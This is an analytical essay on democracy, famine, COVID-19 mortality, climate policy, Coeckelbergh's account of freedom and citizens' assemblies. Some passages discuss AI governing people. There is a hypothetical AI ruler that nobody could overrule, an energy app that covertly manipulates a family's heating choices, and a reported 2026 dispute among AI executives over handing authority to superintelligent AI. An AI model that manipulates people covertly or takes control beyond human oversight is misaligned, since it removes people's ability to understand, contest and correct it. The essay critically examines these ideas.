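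His starkest contrast is between China and India. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, while the government kept the policies that caused it for three years. No opposition party or free newspaper could attack those policies. India had famines under British rule, the last of them in 1943, but they stopped after independence in 1947, though the country remained very poor. Botswana's government also fed its people through severe drought in the early 1980s.

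Sen's claim about famines applies only to independent democracies, and he attributes the earlier famines in Ireland and India to "alien rule". Britain had a parliament and newspapers, but the starving had little or no power to vote its government out. Most of the people a rich country's emissions will harm are in a similar position, because they live elsewhere or have not been born. Sen's argument therefore gives good reason to expect a democracy to help its own citizens through a drought, but much less reason to expect it to cut emissions for the sake of people abroad.

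Some critics doubt that democracies always protect even their own citizens. In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue that if a famine affects few voters, a government may lose more support by acting than by doing nothing, because it must take the money for relief from people who are not hungry. Autocrats face the same choice, but they can protect themselves by helping only the members of the elite who are affected. A democratic government depends on the support of more people, so it is more likely to choose relief that reaches everyone.

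Sen and the economist Jean Drèze had counted the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as a famine averted. Official records suggest 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that would be 50,000 and 175,000 deaths, though some demographers think the records are too poor to support any such figure. The central government at first refused to accept how severe the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost the election, and its successor declared one. Most of the grain that eventually arrived was American aid.

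Plümper and Neumayer also compared 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They found that famine deaths can occur in democracies but tend to be fewer than in autocracies. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) describes another exception, a famine that occurred despite pluralistic institutions, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food security. Rubin mainly blames the weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on. Sen's rule therefore has exceptions, but a weaker form of his explanation still holds: elections push governments towards relief when enough voters are in danger and the state can afford to help.

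### COVID-19

The pandemic was a harder test, because speed and coercion seemed to help. China built a hospital in days and locked down tens of millions of people, and early studies found fewer COVID-19 deaths in autocracies. But those studies relied on official death counts. *Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* reports that governments had attributed about 5.4 million deaths to the disease by the end of 2021, while estimates of *excess deaths*, or deaths above the number normally expected, ranged from 12 to 22 million.

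In *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) compared reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2021, controlling for infection rates, age, income, vaccination, government effectiveness and other factors. Among 93 countries with usable records of total deaths, the more democratic countries reported more COVID-19 deaths but had somewhat fewer excess deaths. The difference in excess deaths was only marginally significant, and it was not significant in a sample of 158 countries that included modelled estimates.

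A much firmer finding was that the gap between the two measures was larger in autocracies in both samples. In the more reliable sample, the most autocratic countries missed 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic countries did. In a country of 50 million, that difference is 6,350 deaths a month. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

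Excess deaths are an imperfect measure too. They include people who died because they avoided hospitals, and lockdowns lowered the total by preventing flu. Where a government published no figures for total deaths, the World Health Organization's model used the official COVID-19 count as one of its inputs, so a falsely low count would also lower the estimate. This would tend to make autocracies look more successful than they were.

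Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, used The Economist's estimates of excess deaths for up to 175 countries. They found no clear overall link between democracy and actual deaths. But among countries with high *state capacity*, meaning a state that can carry out its policies, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies. They also cite research showing that democracies waited for more deaths before imposing lockdowns. So autocracies may well have acted faster, but the overall figures don't clearly show that this saved lives.

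*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) reports the result that looks most favourable to democracy. Across 80 countries in 2020, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, compared with an average of 923. However, only ten of the countries were authoritarian, and the index also covers how well the government functions and how far citizens support democracy. When the researchers tested these parts separately, a point for elections and pluralism was associated with about 76 fewer deaths per million, a point for the functioning of government with 203 fewer, and a point for political culture with 327 fewer. Competent administration and public trust may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of elections.

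Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, tested many combinations of possible causes, from diabetes to the number of hospital beds. The rule of law and control of corruption were robust predictors of excess deaths in 2020. The rule of law is central to constitutional democracy, but an autocracy such as Singapore can also score well on it. These studies make it hard to argue that a country would have saved lives by becoming less democratic just before the pandemic, though none shows that becoming more democratic would have helped.

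### Gardiner's three questions

If democracy has these advantages, its poor climate record needs explaining. In *Why Climate Action Demands Democracy*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner warns against simply calling the present system democratic and then blaming democracy for its failures.

Gardiner doubts that the failing system is democratic, mainly because the climate problem is global and democracy is not. He adds that large state-owned energy companies produce much of the world's fossil fuel, and that few of the countries involved are democracies. He also notes that some scholars class the United States as an oligarchy, much as the ZNetwork article did. But reclassifying democracies when they fail is also arguing by definition, this time in democracy's favour.

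The most serious evidence that democratic features cause failures in climate policy involves industry and unions. In *Carbon Captured*, the political scientist Mildenberger uses the term "double representation" to describe polluters having allies on both sides of politics. Business associations on the right fight the costs of climate policy, and industrial unions that fear job losses resist it on the left. Changing the party in power may therefore not remove the polluters' influence. Supporters of climate action also come from both sides, and Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) explains that their coalitions are often too weak and scattered to pass laws.

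Resistance to climate policy is partly a result of democracy, since people in a free country may organise to protect their jobs and profits. Ordinary people have a stake in the present energy system as well as the rich. Lazar and Wallace point out that their homes, cars and pensions get much of their value from it. But dictatorship does not solve the problem. Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, conclude that pro-carbon interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike, sometimes to very similar degrees. Where the state owns the oil company, the industry has little need to lobby because it is already part of the government.

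Industries can also come to support climate policy. *The Decarbonization Bargain* attributes the recent rise in public spending on climate policy partly to carmakers, electricity companies and energy-intensive manufacturers. Researchers used to count these industries as opponents, but unlike coal mines, they can keep making much the same products without the emissions.

Supporters of authoritarian rule often say that a ruler who never faces an election can plan further ahead. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, suggests that scholars should examine how time horizons differ between regimes instead of assuming that non-democracies have longer ones. On the podcast, the political scientist Nic Cheeseman, who interviewed Lazar and Wallace, shared Müller's doubt that such a ruler would want climate measures at all, since even a ruler with a long horizon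 worries about public anger and economic damage.

China is the obvious counterexample, because long-term state planning has helped it expand renewable energy very quickly. In *The Perils of Climate Alarmism*, the political scientist Riofrancos (2025) attributes this to specific institutions, not to authoritarianism itself. If she is right, democracies could copy some of the planning without the repression, although Wallace reports her concern that such planning may be hard to reconcile with electoral cycles. Cheeseman objected to comparing ordinary democracies with the most successful autocracies, because most autocracies do much worse.

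### The tyranny of the contemporary

However, elections don't protect future generations from what Gardiner calls the "tyranny of the contemporary". Each generation can take modest benefits for itself and leave the costs to later ones, until the accumulated harm becomes catastrophic. This is harder to solve than the problem of the ten countries. A country can reduce its own effort next year if its neighbour cheats this year, but people born in 2100 can't reward or punish anyone who is in power now. They can't vote now either, so they don't benefit from the pressure that makes governments prevent famines.

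Gardiner considers several reasons why a generation might behave like this. It may be ruthless, shallow or afraid of change, or it may care about the future but lack institutions that turn this concern into policy, which he calls a *governance gap*. He emphasises the gap most, and proposes a global convention to recommend ways to fill it. He sees signs of it in weak enforcement and in distant targets such as "net zero by 2050", which today's leaders will not be in office to meet. He suspects that authoritarian rule would only strengthen the older and richer people who benefit from delay.

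This argument supports changing democracies as well as keeping them. In *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy* (2025), the political theorist Elisabeth Ellis criticises Lazar and Wallace for treating the choice as one between existing democracies and authoritarian alternatives. Lazar and Wallace answer in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025) that they do not endorse the institutional status quo, and that the ability to change institutions is one of the strengths they had in mind.

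The blind spot may be shrinking for climate change. Wallace said on the podcast that people are increasingly suffering from it now, which should put more pressure on politicians to act soon. The blind spot may be smaller still for AI, because if the technology keeps advancing at its recent pace, most people at risk are already alive and many can vote. But voters respond most readily to harm they can see. CO2 is already in the air by the time they see the harm it does, and a dangerous AI model could be on thousands of computers before it hurt anyone.

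## The argument that freedom is more than being left alone

Lazar and Wallace object to authoritarian rule mostly because it works badly. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, imagines a ruler that does save the planet and asks what people would have lost. He thinks the answer depends on what freedom is, and that people who define freedom as being left alone miss most of what makes it valuable.

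### A green world that is also a prison

The review *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022) retells the book's opening story, in which an eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find that his side has won. People and nature are safe, but only because smart technologies control and manipulate everyone's behaviour, so the world outside is a much bigger prison.

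An AI governs in the fullest version of this world. Coeckelbergh compares the case for such a ruler to a speech in Dostoyevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*. Christ returns to Seville, where the Grand Inquisitor locks him up and tells him that free will is a burden and that the Church has relieved people of it. In the green version of this argument, an AI relieves people of the decision because they would destroy the planet if left to themselves. Hobbes wanted a sovereign because people threaten one another. The Inquisitor's view is more insulting because he also thinks most people are unfit to choose.

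This leads Coeckelbergh to his dilemma between laissez-faire and green authoritarianism. He relies on the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin's famous distinction between *negative freedom*, which is the absence of interference by others, and *positive freedom*, which is being one's own master. Coercion takes away negative freedom, but manipulation can take away positive freedom even when negative freedom remains intact.

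The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defends a third idea, *non-domination*, which is freedom from anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may go months without interference, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master staying kind. An AI ruler that nobody could overrule would be in the master's position, however gently it governed.

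### Four ways to turn down the heating

Suppose that a family heats its flat to 22°C with gas, and the government would like it to make do with 19°C.

The government could ban heating above 19°C. The family would lose negative freedom, because it could no longer do something it wants to do. It would keep more of its positive freedom than one might expect, because it would know the rule and could think it stupid and campaign against it. Whether the ban dominates the family depends on who controls it. Pettit does not count interference as domination if the people subject to it control it on equal terms. A parliament's ban could pass that test if courts could review it, sick people could get exemptions and voters could get rid of it. The same ban would fail the test if it came from a ruler whom nobody could remove.

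A tax leaves the family more choice. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a family that burns 12,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year pays €360. The government still interferes, since nobody may refuse to pay, but the family can stay at 22°C if it thinks the warmth is worth the money. How much choice this leaves depends on income. The tax takes 1.8% of an income of €20,000 and 0.18% of one of €200,000, so for some families it may work much like a ban. As with the ban, citizens avoid domination only if they can contest and change the tax.

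The government could also require manufacturers to sell thermostats preset to 19°C, which the family could easily change. This is a *nudge*, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised for arranging choices to steer people towards one option while leaving the others open. Nobody coerces the family, so it keeps its negative freedom. But a default works largely because people never get round to changing it, or assume that somebody sensible chose it. Coeckelbergh therefore objects that nudging bypasses autonomous and rational decisions, and that covert manipulation arguably has no place in a liberal democracy.

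This objection seems too strong when applied to a thermostat's default setting. Every thermostat has to leave the factory set to some temperature, and a default of 22°C would steer people too. The display shows the setting, and the manufacturer could print the reason for it on the box. A family that reads this and leaves the setting alone has used its judgement. Another family may never notice the setting, but it would not have chosen 22°C either if that had been the default. How far a nudge bypasses judgement therefore depends on how easily people can see and undo it. Officials who set a visible default also dominate nobody if citizens can challenge them.

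An AI system could steer the family without its knowledge. Suppose the energy supplier's app learns which messages affect this household, when to send them, and whether comparisons with the neighbours work better than warnings about the bill. The app never touches the thermostat, but the family turns the heating down and thinks this was its own idea. Nobody has forced the family to do this, so its negative freedom looks untouched. Its positive freedom has suffered more than under any of the other measures, because people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about. The supplier also dominates the family if no outsider can inspect the system or change its goal. Next winter the supplier might aim for 17°C, or might use the app to sell more gas instead.

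A government that looked only for the least coercive measure would prefer the app to the tax, and the tax to the ban. But the app ranks last if the measures are judged by whether the family can understand and contest what others are doing to it. Coeckelbergh thinks that environmental regulation in the European Union has helped, and that climate policy seems to need both coercion and nudging.

### Freedom as what people can actually do

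Democracies have options between laissez-faire and authoritarianism, such as a gas tax that a parliament passes and can repeal. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that many European countries already look for such a middle way. But he also wants to change the idea of freedom that makes every such measure look like a loss of freedom.

He starts from the *capabilities approach* of Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They hold that freedom is what people are actually able to do and be, such as living a long life or taking part in politics, and that formal rights and money matter because of what people can do with them. Sen's work on famine was similarly concerned with what people can actually obtain.

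Two families may have the same income and pay the same gas tax. One lives in a well-insulated flat, and the other rents a draughty one and looks after a grandmother with bad lungs. The law interferes with them equally, but only the first can keep warm at a reasonable cost. Someone who cares about capability will see the second family's position as a loss of freedom that the government has reason to correct.

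The government could start by returning the revenue in equal shares. If the average household burns 12,000 kilowatt-hours, each household gets €360 back. A family that uses 8,000 pays €240 and gains €120, while the owners of a large house who use 25,000 pay €750 and lose €390. Everyone still saves 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour they don't burn, so they still have a reason to turn the heating down. The family in the draughty flat may still lose money, because it can't use less gas without letting the grandmother get cold. It needs better windows, which its landlord would have to install.

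If freedom includes capability, climate damage can also reduce it. A flood that destroys a village takes away much of what its people could do with their lives. Defining freedom only as non-interference makes it easy to call the gas tax a loss of freedom and the flood bad luck. Coeckelbergh insists on the capabilities of *all* people, including Pacific islanders and people living through long droughts, who are more vulnerable to warming than most residents of Western cities. A climate policy that restricts one group's freedom may therefore protect another's. Coeckelbergh doesn't explain how to compare the two.

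Coeckelbergh next proposes showing who causes the harm. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is a metaphor for how many people's separate choices can produce a result that none of them intended. Coeckelbergh argues that some people have "bigger hands" than others in climate change, even though humanity in general can seem to have caused it. These people contribute more to the problem and profit more from it, so he thinks they should carry more of the responsibility. According to Ritter, he would use AI to show who does the damage and who is most exposed to it. In the heating example, the records might point to the landlord who won't replace the windows, while public campaigns tell the tenant to wear a jumper.

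This is attractive, but a system that can trace emissions to each household could also help a green dictatorship find people to punish. Governments can reduce that danger by publishing the emissions of large companies and landlords without tracking individual households.

Coeckelbergh also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as "organized intelligence", in which citizens take an active part in solving shared problems through imagination and experiment. A city might try the tax and rebate in one district and compulsory insulation in another, ask residents how each policy worked over the winter, and then change the rules. Tenants could contribute what they know about their homes, such as which walls are damp. Such experiments take time, though, and work best when people already agree on the problem. They might also show that voters like cheap gas. Coeckelbergh recognises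 that people who are poor or lack clean water may not see climate change as a priority, but Dewey's method does not settle what should happen if they vote accordingly.

### Can positive freedom excuse coercion?

Berlin worried about arguments of this type. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described how the ideal of being one's own master can turn into its opposite. People first divide the self into a higher, rational part and a lower, impulsive part. Someone who claims to know what other people's higher selves want can then force them to act against their expressed wishes and say that this sets them free.

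An official could easily do this to the family by saying that its members, like all rational people, really want a liveable planet, and that the 19°C limit therefore makes them freer. The Grand Inquisitor would not need this argument, since he admits that he is taking freedom away.

Coeckelbergh's view offers some protection against this. By Ritter's account, he rejects paternalism, does not put any collective identity above individual freedom, and wants citizens to work out the common good democratically rather than derive it from nature or tradition. People may also choose not to use a capability. Someone who can afford to heat a room to 19°C but prefers to sit in the cold still has that capability.

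Yet someone has to decide which capabilities count. Nussbaum offers a list of ten, while Sen leaves the choice to public discussion. The danger Berlin described returns if an expert body or an AI sets a list that nobody can amend. The Czech philosopher Břetislav Horyna (2025), in a review of the Czech edition, *Zelený Leviathan aneb Poetika politické svobody*, objects that Coeckelbergh treats the politically relevant "good" as universal. Horyna considers this a claim about metaphysics, not political philosophy. Anyone who believed they had found the universal good would have a reason to stop listening to voters.

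Governments can avoid most of this trouble by arguing only that the family's emissions should be limited because they harm other people. They don't need to claim that the family will be freer, or that the government knows what is good for it. For the same reason, "paternalism" is a slightly misleading word for much climate policy, which restricts people to protect others, as a law against dumping waste in a river does. Berlin accepted that a society may have to give up some liberty for the sake of justice or other people's liberty, but he wanted it to admit that this was a loss. The admission matters because a government that says it is liberating people may think it has no restriction to defend.

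### Who would run it?

Ritter calls the book extremely valuable, mainly for showing that liberals can respond to climate change if they give up an overly narrow idea of freedom. But he notes that it gives no specific instructions for the present crisis. He also asks whether strong, democratic institutions with global reach are politically possible, and whether countries could reform education enough for people to understand what is happening to the world.

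The most damaging criticism is that the argument lacks detail about institutions, which are part of the dilemma. People who agree that every family should be able to keep warm, and should have a say in how, still need to know who sets the gas tax, who inspects the supplier's app, and whose view prevails when a city and a national government disagree. Coeckelbergh says that citizens should "politically and democratically negotiate" the distribution of capabilities, and that the ideal could guide software developers. He doesn't say which body would hold the negotiation or what it could do to a company that ignored the result. Citizens' assemblies might fill part of this gap within a country, but a global assembly would have no world government to carry out its decisions.

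Horyna objects partly to Coeckelbergh's method, which he thinks keeps setting up pairs of opposites and then recommending a third way, when there are usually others. The heating example supports this, since a ban, a tax and a default are three different answers to a problem for which the dilemma allows only two. Horyna also finds the demand for "relational" freedom unclear, because everything has relations to something and he doesn't see what it would mean to require them.

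He adds that the book largely plays down corporate capitalism. A paternalist rules you because he thinks he knows what is best for you, whereas a corporation, in Horyna's view, does it for its own benefit. The criticism isn't quite fair to Coeckelbergh, whose essay discusses "tech capitalists" and a "climate proletariat" that might rebel. But it is a good reason to worry about the supplier's app. Companies already use recommendation systems to influence what people buy, while an AI that manipulates people for the planet's sake is still mostly a thought experiment.

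### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about something close to the Grand Inquisitor's offer. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to believe that humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. On this view, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show they are safer.

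Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

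Executives at other companies had already begun to distance themselves from this view, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and he called government by AI a "terrible idea". According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he said that the case against autocratic rule applied equally to rule by AI. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

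Amodei separated this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had a "mixed" view of these, because automation could save many lives, but some uses might have to slow down or stop while people adapted to job losses. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, adds that he also thought it might be necessary to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him on that point. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

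Wang, Altman and Amodei all publicly oppose government by AI. The people who expect or welcome it are mostly anonymous. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told Teslo that he expected a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). This was not his preference, but he thought it better than everyone dying. He saw no other option after superintelligence, and did not claim, as the Inquisitor did, that people were too weak for freedom.

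Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He says people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it is good, according to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects this attitude, arguing that people who hold it would have predicted far more unemployment from today's AI than there has been. He accepts that he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the essay version of his lecture, states that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

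The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all, a question he thinks the executives have skipped. He quotes Amodei's remark from February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document setting out how the model should behave, but not yet, "because the legislative process is so slow". Anthropic did once invite about 1,000 Americans to help revise that document, but Lovely objects that the company alone decides whether to use such advice. In September, Amodei said he might favour some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, though it would be "the work of years". Until governments have that power, the public is in much the same position as Pettit's slave with the kind master, because the company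 may listen to people but they can't make it do so.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it may be hard to maintain. An AI that controls the heating in one flat is doing a chore, and the family can unplug it. If the same system runs the heating in ten million homes and decides during a cold spell which districts get less gas, it is making the kind of decision people expect a government to make. This could happen without a vote in any parliament, because each household and gas company could have bought the software for its own good reasons. Whether citizens still governed would depend on whether they could find out how the system rationed the gas, change its priorities and run the network without it. They could not run the network without it if the gas companies had let go of all the engineers who knew how.

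## The argument for citizens' assemblies with real authority

Coeckelbergh wants citizens to negotiate how a society shares out freedoms and burdens, but he doesn't name a body in which they could do it. Mittiga does name one. He now favours climate assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate, and then make recommendations or decisions. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* counts well over 700 of them since 2004, most of which could only make recommendations.

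On this view, democracies do badly on climate because they are not democratic enough. Mittiga thinks "carbon capital", mainly the fossil fuel industry and big agriculture, has captured Western governments. In *Democracy and the Challenge of Climate Change*, Lindvall (2021) also blames fossil fuel lobbying, along with short-term thinking. Lindvall recommends more citizen participation, though as a way to repair elected government.

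Mittiga doesn't expect captured governments to give power away. He wants mass protest and civil disobedience to educate the public, make it harder for polluting industries to operate, and push governments either to act or to hand authority to bodies that will. He points out that protest helped to win women's suffrage and civil rights and to end apartheid. But those movements wanted rights that other people already had, whereas climate protesters often want other people to pay for something or stop doing it. Other groups can also use disruption to oppose climate policy. The *gilets jaunes* occupied roundabouts for months, and the carbon tax rise they opposed never took effect. If protest has democratic authority because many people are angry enough to join it, their protest had that authority too. An assembly has an advantage here because a lottery also selects people who didn't protest, including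 those whose lives the protests disrupted.

### Landemore's case for choosing rulers by lot

The political scientist Hélène Landemore would use the lottery for far more than climate policy. In *Politics Without Politicians*, an interview with Chwalisz that shares its title with Landemore's 2026 book, she argues that the 18th century produced an oligarchy that rules by consent rather than reinventing democracy, because elections favour people who are rich, educated, well connected and keen to rule. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of power, including shy people who would never stand for office. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, adds that members face no election or party conference, so they can support measures that cost money now and bring benefits decades later, which matters especially for climate.

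Landemore also thinks that large, diverse groups make good decisions. *Policy by the People*, Porter's review of her book, illustrates the idea with a crowd at a county fair who guessed the weight of an ox. Many of the guesses were wrong, but the median was almost exactly right. The analogy is limited because the ox had a true weight, and errors cancel out best when people guess separately. Members of an assembly listen to the same experts and to each other, and many of their disagreements are about who should pay.

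### How the French climate convention worked

France ran the most ambitious trial. In April 2019, after the *gilets jaunes* protests, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate to find ways to cut French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what thirty researchers observed at the convention.

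To fill an assembly of about 150, the organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 of those willing to take part. They used *stratified* selection, filling quotas so that the group resembled the country. About 17% of French people live in rural areas, for example, so about 26 of 150 seats should go to them. Other quotas covered age, gender, education, region and type of job. Members received €84 a day, plus help with child care and lost income. The whole exercise cost €6.7 million.

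The convention held seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. After hearing from climate scientists, members split into five groups, on housing, work, transport, food and consumption, where they questioned experts and worked out proposals. Between sessions, technical advisers assessed the proposals and lawyers turned them into legal language, and the members revised them when they next met.

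At the end, the members voted on 44 blocks of measures. They approved 43, containing 149 measures, and rejected only a plan to shorten the working week from 35 hours to 28. Most blocks won at least 85% of the vote. Giraudet and colleagues think the procedure helped produce these majorities, because a member who disliked one measure could stop it only by rejecting the whole block. The members also voted without knowing whether the package would achieve the 40% cut. A few days before the vote, they received a rough rating of low, medium or high for each measure, but nobody had estimated the total.

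### What happened to the 149 proposals

Macron rejected three proposals outright: a change to the preamble of the constitution, a 4% tax on company dividends, and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government reworked many of the others into a bill, and the two chambers of parliament agreed on a law in July 2021.

Outsiders disagree about how many of the 149 proposals were adopted. Foulon and Delage's *An Analysis of the Climate Bill* compared them with the bill as it stood in May 2021, before the Senate had reviewed it, and found 18 included "as is", 105 partly adopted and 26 missing. European Alternatives, a campaign group, counted 15 as effectively implemented. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked at the longer term and found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations, or about 30, and another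 51% in modified form.

The "modified" category is broad. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The bill set the limit at two and a half hours, and Foulon and Delage complain that this affected only five routes, which were losing money for Air France anyway. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. The government's own study of the draft bill estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate thought even that was too optimistic.

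When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them repeatedly gave zeros, whatever had happened to the measure, so the average may partly reflect a protest. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale about a promise the state could not keep. That seems fair, but a fifth of the proposals surviving intact is a poor result only compared with the promise of "without filter", and is rather a lot for 150 people with no legal power.

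A government may also adopt a proposal it was going to adopt anyway. In *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, Pfeffer and Newig therefore asked whether policy would have been different without each recommendation. They studied assemblies in France, Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom, Scotland and Berlin. Only those in France and Berlin had any effect, and the French one had the larger effect.

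Pfeffer reports that 67% of about 490 recommendations from these assemblies were more ambitious than government policy and only one was less ambitious, so the members' caution was not to blame. Some of this reflects the question, since people who are asked how to cut emissions are unlikely to propose weaker rules. Still, it counts against the claim that ordinary citizens hold climate policy back.

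### Britain, Ireland and bodies that can decide

Climate Assembly UK used a similar method but had less political backing. Its organisers also chose its 108 members by stratified lottery, and the members learned, deliberated and voted in much the same way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Their 556-page report contained more than 50 recommendations. But the assembly answered to committees of the House of Commons, not to the government, and Pfeffer and Newig found that it had no effect on policy decisions. The French government, by contrast, had promised a great deal in advance, asked for draft laws and kept meeting its assembly's members afterwards.

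This is awkward for Mittiga, because assemblies seem to matter most where leaders already want to listen, and he wants them for countries whose leaders don't. He could answer that this is why assemblies need legal authority. But somebody has to grant that authority, and if the government won't, his proposal depends entirely on the protests.

In Ireland, the authority came from a referendum. A citizens' assembly recommended looser restrictions on abortion, the government put the change to a vote, and in 2018 voters approved it. Irish politicians had widely accepted that the law needed to change but feared a backlash, and the assembly let them share the blame. Abortion was also easier to settle than climate policy in one respect, because a single vote on the constitution can decide the main question. A climate programme needs new spending and rules every year, and each of them gives someone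 a new reason to object.

Permanent citizens' bodies with formal powers are rare. Since 2019, Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a standing council of 24 citizens that chooses topics for assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations, but it can reject them if it explains why. Michigan has gone further, though on a much narrower matter. A commission of 13 ordinary voters chosen by lot (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) draws the state's electoral maps, and the legislature cannot overrule it. Courts can still intervene, and a federal court later ordered new maps for some districts around Detroit. The commission shows that a body chosen by lot can have binding power without centralised control. However, Porter notes that no assembly with the final say on a pressing national issue has clearly succeeded.

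### Assemblies on AI

Assemblies on AI have been smaller and less closely tied to government. In Ireland, IPPOSI, an organisation of patients, charities and researchers, convened a jury of 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that their 25 recommendations included strong legislation and regulation. The jury also held that AI "should always work alongside humans".

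The main Swiss example took place in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to bring together 40 citizens from French-speaking Switzerland. The centre also surveyed 734 residents of the region. The assembly members produced 20 proposals, published in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers hoped to inform public debate but had no power to put the proposals into effect.

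Politicians have shown some interest in doing this on a larger scale. In December 2025, RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that a parliamentary committee wanted a national citizens' assembly on AI. The committee had to repeat the request six months later, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But most companies that build frontier AI are based in the United States and China, so even a binding decision by an Irish or Swiss assembly would affect how people use the models more than how companies build them. Connected by Data, a campaign organisation, has set out five possible designs for global assemblies on AI, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports.

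AI would also be a harder subject than climate. In the French convention, 92% of the members who answered a survey named outside experts among their most important sources, and the climate scientists could start from a large body of agreed findings. The evidence on AI is disputed and often secret, so whoever chose the speakers would have far more influence over the result.

### Who the members are, and who steers them

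The French quotas worked fairly well, although managers and professionals were overrepresented (13.8% of members, 9.2% of the population) and skilled industrial workers were underrepresented (8.2% of members, 13.3% of the population). The members' general political views were close to the public's, but they cared more about the environment. That was hard to avoid, since people could decline to take part and the organisers, unlike those of Climate Assembly UK, did not select members by their attitudes to climate change.

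Members also change as they learn. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that some become more worried about climate change and many change their own behaviour. Assemblies are partly meant to have this effect, since they are supposed to find out what the public would think if it had the time. But the more an assembly succeeds at this, the less its members resemble the people who will have to live with their decisions.

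The organisers had a good deal of control over the agenda. A governance committee chose the five French working groups, which left nuclear power largely undiscussed even though it generates most of France's electricity. But the members could resist. At the start, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher carbon tax. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted the economists who had come to discuss the tax, and the convention never took it up again.

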